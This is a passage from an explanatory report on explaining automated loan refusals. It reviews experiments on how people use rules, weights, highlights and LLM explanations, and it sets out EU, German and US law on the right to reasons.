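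In their own experiment, Rawshan, Wang and Lim recruited 340 people online. Neural networks classified wines as good or poor and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features. Some participants saw a small decision tree that imitated the network, others a table of weights, and others a mixture of both. These were global explanations, so participants could learn one tree or one set of weights and apply it to every case, which an applicant who gets a local rule cannot do. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory, and learned the network's decision after each one.

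With a tree on screen, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time on both, where guessing would give 50%. Having the explanation on screen made no significant difference for people given weights. When working from memory, people did better on wine with weights than with a tree (72.3% against 63.9%). When they could see the explanation, they did better on mushrooms with a tree (78.7% against 65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom data suited a tree because the relationships in them are less linear. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

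Rules are hard to remember because they contain exact numbers. In a preliminary study with 24 students, one student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. People can remember that alcohol counts in a wine's favour without remembering any number, but a rule remembered with the wrong number may give the wrong answer. This is a minor problem for a refused applicant, who can look up the rule in the refusal letter.

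Two features of the experiment limit what a lender can learn from it. Every participant received some explanation, so the results don't show how much better people did than if they had only watched the network's decisions. The experiment also excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check, although a lender has to write to people like them too.

Rawshan and colleagues also asked participants to reverse the network's decision by changing one feature, which is closer to what an applicant wants to do. For wine, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and people with rules in 26.8%, but the difference for mushrooms was not significant. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they had read. The tree only approximates the network, so crossing the tree's threshold by a little often leaves the network's decision unchanged.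 LORE's counterfactual rules, which also come from an approximate tree, failed 41% of the time when researchers went only just past their thresholds.

### Longer rules

Methods that search for rules favour short ones, partly on the assumption that people find them easier to use. Rawshan and colleagues compared trees with two and three levels of questions and found no significant difference in how well people did. But this range is too narrow to show whether people can apply much longer rules, such as the longest anchors for a reoffending model, which had 17 conditions.

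People may find a longer rule more convincing than a short one. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of rules from online workers. The workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they weakly preferred longer ones.

With the loan model, for example, "insufficient income, high debt and no guarantor" may sound like a more thorough reason for the refusal than "high debt and no guarantor" to the applicant who has only a steady job. But the income condition is unnecessary and halves the number of cases the rule covers. A friend with a good income, high debt and no guarantor could read the longer rule and wrongly expect to be approved.

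### How accurate an explanation has to be

Developers compete for small improvements in faithfulness, assuming that this will help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption with 200 people. Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. The AI classified each line by a single stretch of it, choosing A if that stretch had a peak and B if it had a dip. The stretch was in a different place on each line, and similar peaks and dips occurred elsewhere by chance, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band, to know where to look.

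The band covered exactly the right stretch for one group. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
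| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% and 55%, people did little better than a coin toss. The difference in performance between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 15 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a slightly wrong explanation does any harm.

The averages hide a split between participants. With a perfect explanation, fewer than half of them (23 of 51) got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, and many of the others got only about half right. With the 70% and 55% explanations, nobody got more than 15 right. Baer and colleagues conclude that worse explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

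People could also predict the AI well without knowing its rule. Of the 23 people who predicted it well, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a different pattern and two described none. Someone like those nine might correctly predict that the bank would refuse them again but give the wrong grounds in an appeal.

These figures don't translate directly to rules, so the experiment doesn't set a minimum precision for them. A band that is 70% in the right place still points roughly to the right area, while a rule with a precision of 0.7 gives the wrong decision for three in ten of the cases it covers. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that gaining a few points on a faithfulness score will make a difference to readers.

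### Making better decisions

A loan officer who receives a model's advice has to judge whether the borrower will repay. Being able to predict the model's output is useful for this only if it helps the officer decide when to follow the advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine the results of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents find the papers and extract the results, and the analysis updates itself as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the comparisons measured how the AI performed alone.

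The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This appears to contradict the same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports that the earlier meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That meta-analysis combined 370 comparisons, mostly of older kinds of AI.

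The two findings may both be right, since the systems differ so much. A classifier gives a one-word answer, and the explanation is added to it separately. With a chatbot, much of the help is often in the explanation itself, such as the steps of a calculation that the person can check. The new result may also have nothing to do with explanations. The studies that provided them may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causes. They tested many characteristics of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. They also measured improvement against people who had no AI, so an explanation that only persuaded people to follow a good AI more often would look helpful.

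### How much an explanation could have helped

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, or there may have been nothing for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a way to tell these apart. Let R(V) be the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the information V and how it relates to the outcome. They then compare three quantities:

possible gain = R(features of the case) − R(no information about the case)

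room left by the person = R(features of the case) − R(the person's unaided decisions)

actual gain = people's score with the explanation − their score without it

Software calculates an explanation from the features of the case and the model's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing from the explanation, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove. Explanations can help only because people don't fully use the information they have.

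For example, suppose that 60% of a bank's applicants would repay. Lending to everyone would be right 60% of the time, and ideal use of the application form would raise this to 80%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Now suppose that someone who knew only one particular officer's unaided verdicts could be right 78% of the time. Those verdicts already capture 18 of the 20 points, so an explanation could add at most 2. If it doesn't help this officer, that is hardly evidence against the explanation, which might still help a new colleague a great deal.

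Guo and colleagues applied this calculation to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. They were poor at this on their own, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were favourable. They were already good at this, and four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The experimenters could have predicted this disappointing result by applying the calculation to a pilot in which people worked without explanations.

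The experiment with fake reviews had another condition, in which the software highlighted words at random. This raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the model or the review, so much of the benefit of the LIME highlights probably had little to do with which words they marked. People may have followed the AI's advice more readily when it came with something that looked like a reason. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether the real highlights were better than the random ones. Most of the experiments described so far had no condition with random explanations, so they can't separate this effect from the benefit of an explanation's content.

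### Noticing that the model is wrong

Lenders and regulators often hope that a person who sees the model's reasons will catch its mistakes, but that requires the person to read the reasons. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to study trust, but became interested in whether people were reading the explanations.

In one study, researchers analysed the answers of 283 people who judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer to show they were paying attention. Of the people who received it,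 87% didn't follow it. A few may have read the instruction and been reluctant to give an answer they knew was wrong, but most had probably not read that far. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on their final choice.

In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to study its explanation. In general, they spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that explanations are least likely to help people catch mistakes they share with the AI. If an officer and a model both undervalue income from self-employment, the refusal will look right to the officer, who will move on without studying the explanation.

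When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it 43% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Written text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Written text, some experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
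| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

A useful explanation would make people more likely to accept the AI's advice when it is right and less likely to accept it when it is wrong. The written text made people without experience of AI likely to accept the advice in both cases. The exact figures for these subgroups are unreliable because the subgroups are small and Spillner and colleagues looked at them only after seeing the data. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the students would have been served just as well by the AI alone.

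### Trusting the result

A language model can write a more persuasive explanation on request. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, predict people's incomes and students' exam results and explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases and saw either one of these styles throughout or the predictions alone.

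None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive ones to lower it. People with neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. An exploratory analysis suggests that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so the extra good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found it overdone.

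More trust is an improvement only when the model deserves it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested explanations of a loan model that did not deserve trust. They trained the model on census data that included sex. It gave a loan to 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a set of test cases. The 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, each looked at seven decisions with explanations and answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

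The 438 people in the first part of the study each saw one of six kinds of explanation. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), seemingly because they could see its bias. Understanding had no significant effect on trust once the researchers controlled for how biased people thought the model was. People shown anchors had the lowest average score for understanding (23.0, compared with 41.2 for LIME), but the questions put them at a disadvantage. Participants had to say which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards the decision, and a rule doesn't show either of these directly, as a list of weights does.

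Three further experiments support the idea that seeing the bias is what lowers trust:

- Adding explicit numbers to a chart that had lacked them improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26.
- Replacing the model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44.
- Redesigning the explanation so that the bias was harder to notice raised trust by 0.20, although the model stayed the same.

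A lender that measures only trust would count the last two as the same kind of success. The redesign also takes much less work than making the model fairer.

Acceptance has a similar problem. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

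UCD Smurfit School presents this result as good news for the legitimacy of courts, which it is if the rulings are right. If a ruling is wrong, an explanation that makes people less likely to appeal harms them, and the average doesn't separate right rulings from wrong ones. According to the researchers, explanations worked mainly because people took them as a sign of respect, and people may well take a false explanation the same way. The participants were also only imagining a ruling, so it is hard to know how many would have appealed against a real one.

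### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they found it clear, complete and helpful. In the experiment with wavy lines, 59% of the people with a perfect explanation agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those whose explanation was 70% correct and 37% of those whose explanation was 55% correct. But the last two groups were barely better than chance at predicting what the AI would do. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with success among people with perfect explanations (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly showed no clear correlation in the other groups.

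The people who judged the biased loan model were only slightly better at rating their own understanding of it. The correlation between their ratings and their performance was 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about 11% of the variation in performance.

People can't easily tell whether an explanation has given them the right idea of the model, because they would need to compare their idea with the model, and the explanation is usually all they have. They rate what they can observe, such as whether the text reads well and agrees with what they already believed. The outcome also affects their judgment. Kaufman and colleagues found that people trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. This difference (1.26 standard deviations) was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the explanations. If a lender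 surveyed its customers, their answers would probably depend mostly on whether they had been approved.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because a lender should know if people find its letter rude or too hard to read. But high ratings are not evidence that people can use the explanation.

### A test for someone who has been refused

An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know whether the lender made a mistake, whether an appeal is worthwhile and what would lead to approval. Predicting the model's decisions about other people is of little use to the applicant. An experiment could directly measure whether an explanation helps applicants answer their own questions.

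Participants would play the applicant, each receiving a refusal from the loan model and a folder with payslips, bank statements and perhaps a guarantor's letter. In half of the folders, the lender's record would be correct, and in the rest it would contain an error that caused the refusal, such as a guarantor entered as missing. Participants would be split into five groups, which would receive no reasons, a proved rule, a list of weights, a rule with a counterfactual, or a reason that belonged to a different applicant. The last group is the equivalent of the random highlights and would show how much of any benefit came simply from receiving a reason.

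The experimenters would then record three things:

- how many participants found the wrong entry
- how many appealed, counted separately for wrong and correct refusals
- how often the model approved the application after participants made the change they thought would help

Counting appeals against wrong and correct refusals separately is essential. Suppose that half of all refusals are wrong and that, without reasons, people appeal against 60% of the wrong refusals and 50% of the correct ones. A good explanation might change these figures to 70% and 20%, lowering the overall rate from 55% to 45%. A soothing letter that lowered both figures to 45% would produce the same overall rate but leave more of the wrongly refused applicants without a loan.

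Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Each group would need about 93 people with a wrong record to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 50% in the share who find the error, at the usual 5% significance level. Only half of the folders contain an error, so each group would need about 186 people in total. Five groups would need about 930 people, somewhat more than the 818 in the study of the biased loan model.

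Proved rules should be good at exposing errors, because each one includes at least one feature from every set of changes that would reverse the decision. If correcting a single entry would reverse it, that entry must be in the rule. For example, if the lender has overlooked a guarantor, "high debt and no guarantor" and "insufficient income and no guarantor" both point to the wrong entry. If correcting two wrong entries together would reverse the refusal, every proved rule contains at least one of them. An anchor may contain neither, because the corrected application could be one of its exceptions. A list of the top few weights may also leave out the entries that matter. The bank's procedure for refusal notices, for example, left out two factors that would each have lowered the risk score the most.

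That argument establishes only that the wrong entry is in the letter, not that the applicant would check it. The people who spent less than five seconds on a decision give some reason to doubt that applicants would. But those people were judging strangers for a small fee, and someone who has just lost a mortgage may read more carefully.

Some existing experiments come close to parts of this test. Participants who tried to reverse a network's decision about a wine were doing what an applicant does after a refusal, except that they could change only one feature and changes took no money or effort. The court study measured only whether participants intended to appeal. None of these experiments gave people an incorrect refusal and measured whether they got it reversed. A lender could run the test without recruiting participants by sending customers different versions of its refusal letter at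 random, then counting how many errors they found and how many refusals it had to overturn.

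## What a person refused by an automated system must be told

In the European Union, a person refused by an automated system can demand to know how it used their data. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Neither legal system requires precision figures, Shapley values or sufficient reasons, so the lender has to work out which kind of explanation would comply.

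### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

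Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual automated decision, because only its preamble, which is not binding, mentions one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people do have this right.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain the rating, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought the customer needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned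 to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its model is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, because people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. However, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The CJEU did not decide how many such changes a company has to describe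 or whether they must be feasible for the person.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes the duty as enabling people to understand which of their data the company used and how. This is a problem for short rules, which deliberately leave out most of the data.

The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that claims this must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general principle, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority that receives the model this way could prove that a rule holds or search for exceptions to it.

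### SCHUFA's move to points that people can add up

Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, describes SCHUFA as Germany's largest credit agency, a private company with data on more than 68 million people. For years it could keep its method secret. According to Blasek (2025), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2014 that the formula and its weights were trade secrets and that protecting them took priority over transparency.

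*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how people refused by a bank were sent back and forth between the bank and the credit agency SCHUFA. The bank blamed SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

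SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, the old one used 250 criteria and the new one uses 12, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and whether they have failed to pay bills. Each criterion contributes points to a total between 100 and 999. The dpa-AFX news agency report *ROUNDUP/Schufa öffnet Blackbox* says SCHUFA promised a score that laypeople could recalculate. SCHUFA had previously argued that people could manipulate a fully transparent score.

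Because the points add up, people can work out counterfactuals for themselves. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least 600 points, and an applicant has 560 but could gain 25, 30 and 45 more on three criteria. Either the third gain or the first two together would be enough. But the applicant can work this out only if the bank discloses its cut-off, and some criteria, such as the age of a credit card, improve only with time. The bank may also have used a different score. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reports that SCHUFA will keep separate scores for particular industries and clients until the end of 2028 at the latest.

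### What the German courts and the new law require

A dispute over SCHUFA's old scores reached the Federal Court of Justice. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) reports that SCHUFA answered with tables of scores, ratings and payment probabilities, and referred them to the internet for more. A higher court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how much weight the most important criteria had. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports a similar ruling by the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden in November 2025. The court found that SCHUFA should have explained which factors and weights produced one person's score of 85.96%, after which a lender had rejected that person's loan application.

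On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the Dresden judgments. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the Dresden court had not established that the scores had significantly disadvantaged the four people, as the right to an explanation requires. But the Federal Court made this disadvantage much easier to show. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) says that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, and advises people to keep the refusal letter and a copy of their SCHUFA data showing when SCHUFA sent the score and to whom.

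The judges also considered SCHUFA's 2023 answers inadequate. The case is now back in Dresden, where the court must still decide how far the right to information extends, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*.

The netzpolitik.org article objects that people can examine the calculation only after it has harmed them. The claimants' lawyer had also argued in court that an explanation should let people correct errors before a bank refuses them, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* (2026). This seems right, since a person with a wrong entry would rather find it before applying for a mortgage.

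For credit scores, a new law has largely met the objection. Section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026, and people do not have to show a disadvantage to use it. The text is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report that recommended it to parliament. It covers credit agencies and also companies that calculate their own scores to decide on contracts. On request, whoever calculates a score must disclose:

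- the personal data and criteria used
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence the score most
- how much the score is worth as a forecast
- the scores calculated and who received them

People can also contest a decision based on such a score and have a human decide. The law bars scores from using age, sex, name, address data, social media data or the payments into and out of a bank account.

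Weights are informative when a model only adds up points, but they can be useless when features interact. In the loan model, with all combinations equally likely, income, debt, job and guarantor all have the same weight. A lender that disclosed these weights would give much the same answer as Dun & Bradstreet gave its customer, and the applicant with only a steady job could not tell from them that a guarantor would be enough.

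### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

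Article 86 of the EU AI Act could cover a loan officer's decision based on a model's output, because the decision does not have to be fully automated. But the article's right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it adds little for someone refused without human involvement.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Article 86 applies only if a system counts as high-risk. An applicant who invokes it before those rules apply may therefore face a dispute over whether the right is available yet.

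### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender's stated reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It cannot merely write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

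According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently. Lenders can choose how they select the reasons, but they must not leave out a principal one.

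Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the wording and the purpose of these rules require the reasons to be faithful to the model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, similarly said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. A regulator can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, and Shanklin and colleagues describe that duty as binding in 2026.

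### Five letters to the same applicant

The loan applicant has a steady job, insufficient income, high debt and no guarantor. The table shows the refusal letter the applicant would receive under each form of explanation.

| Form of explanation | Letter | Use to the applicant | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor with a threshold of 0.7 | "You have no guarantor. We refuse 75% of such applications." | Can check one entry and look for a guarantor | The route through income and debt |
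| Proved rule | "You have high debt and no guarantor. We refuse all such applications." | Can check two entries, and knows that reapplying with both unchanged is pointless | That a guarantor would be enough but lower debt would not |
| Feature attribution | "No guarantor −0.35, high debt −0.10, insufficient income −0.10, steady job +0.11." | Can check all four entries | Which changes would lead to approval |
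| Counterfactual | "With a guarantor, we would have approved your application." | Knows one change that works | The other route, and the other entries used |
| Formula | "We approve if income is sufficient and debt is low, or if there is a steady job and a guarantor." | Can work out every decision | Which entries the lender recorded |

The letter with the proved rule is the most dangerous, although it is true. An applicant who reads it may spend a year paying off debts, apply again and get another refusal, because the model also refuses everyone with an insufficient income and no guarantor.

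A US lender could turn the three negative numbers in the attribution into a list of reasons: no guarantor, high debt and insufficient income. The list looks like a good notice under Regulation B because it is specific, has fewer than four entries and names every feature that appears in either proved rule. But it presents the three weaknesses as equals, even though adding a guarantor would reverse the decision and correcting either of the others alone would not.

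The CJEU has explicitly supported the counterfactual under the GDPR, but the letter in the table mentions only one of the four entries the model used, and a strict court could ask for the other three. The formula here is easy to read, so the CJEU's objection to complex formulas wouldn't apply to it, but it would apply to a real model's formula.

The CJEU also requires the explanation to describe what the company "actually applied". It is therefore risky to copy the reasons in a refusal letter straight from a surrogate model, because the counterfactual rules from LORE's surrogate trees often failed when tested on the black box. It is also risky to use a reason that a language model writes for its own decision, however sensible it sounds.

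### A letter that combines them

The lender could get closer to both standards by combining several forms:

> Our system refused your application without human involvement. It used four entries: insufficient income, high debt, a steady job and no guarantor. It refuses everyone who has no guarantor and has either high debt or an insufficient income. If everything else had stayed the same, it would have approved your application with a guarantor, or with both low debt and a sufficient income. If an entry is wrong, you can send us proof. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision.

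The entries come first because mistakes in them are a common complaint. dpa-AFX reports that vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, received 317 complaints about credit ratings in 2024, of which 79% concerned SCHUFA. Dorothea Mohn of vzbv said that bad ratings repeatedly turn out to be based on wrong or disputed data. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) warns that the cases it collected about the new score cannot show how frequent such problems are. Correcting a mistake can also cost money. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) cites a case from the vzbv report in which a person had to pay for an official certificate to correct the age of their home address.

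The combined letter reveals the model's decisions on 8 of the 16 possible applications, which leaves 256 possible models, compared with 4,096 for the proved rule alone. The letter does not reveal that a guarantor helps only someone with a steady job. An applicant who finds a guarantor and then leaves the job will be refused again. The letter therefore needs the phrase "if everything else had stayed the same", and a careful lender would add that the job must continue.

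With 60 features, the letter would have to list 60 entries, and there could be thousands of valid reasons. The lender would have to shorten the letter, because the GDPR requires a concise explanation and the US commentary discourages more than four reasons. The GDPR doesn't specify which true reasons to keep. Regulation B requires the principal ones, but it is debatable whether the loan applicant's debt and income are principal reasons, since improving either one alone would not have changed the decision.
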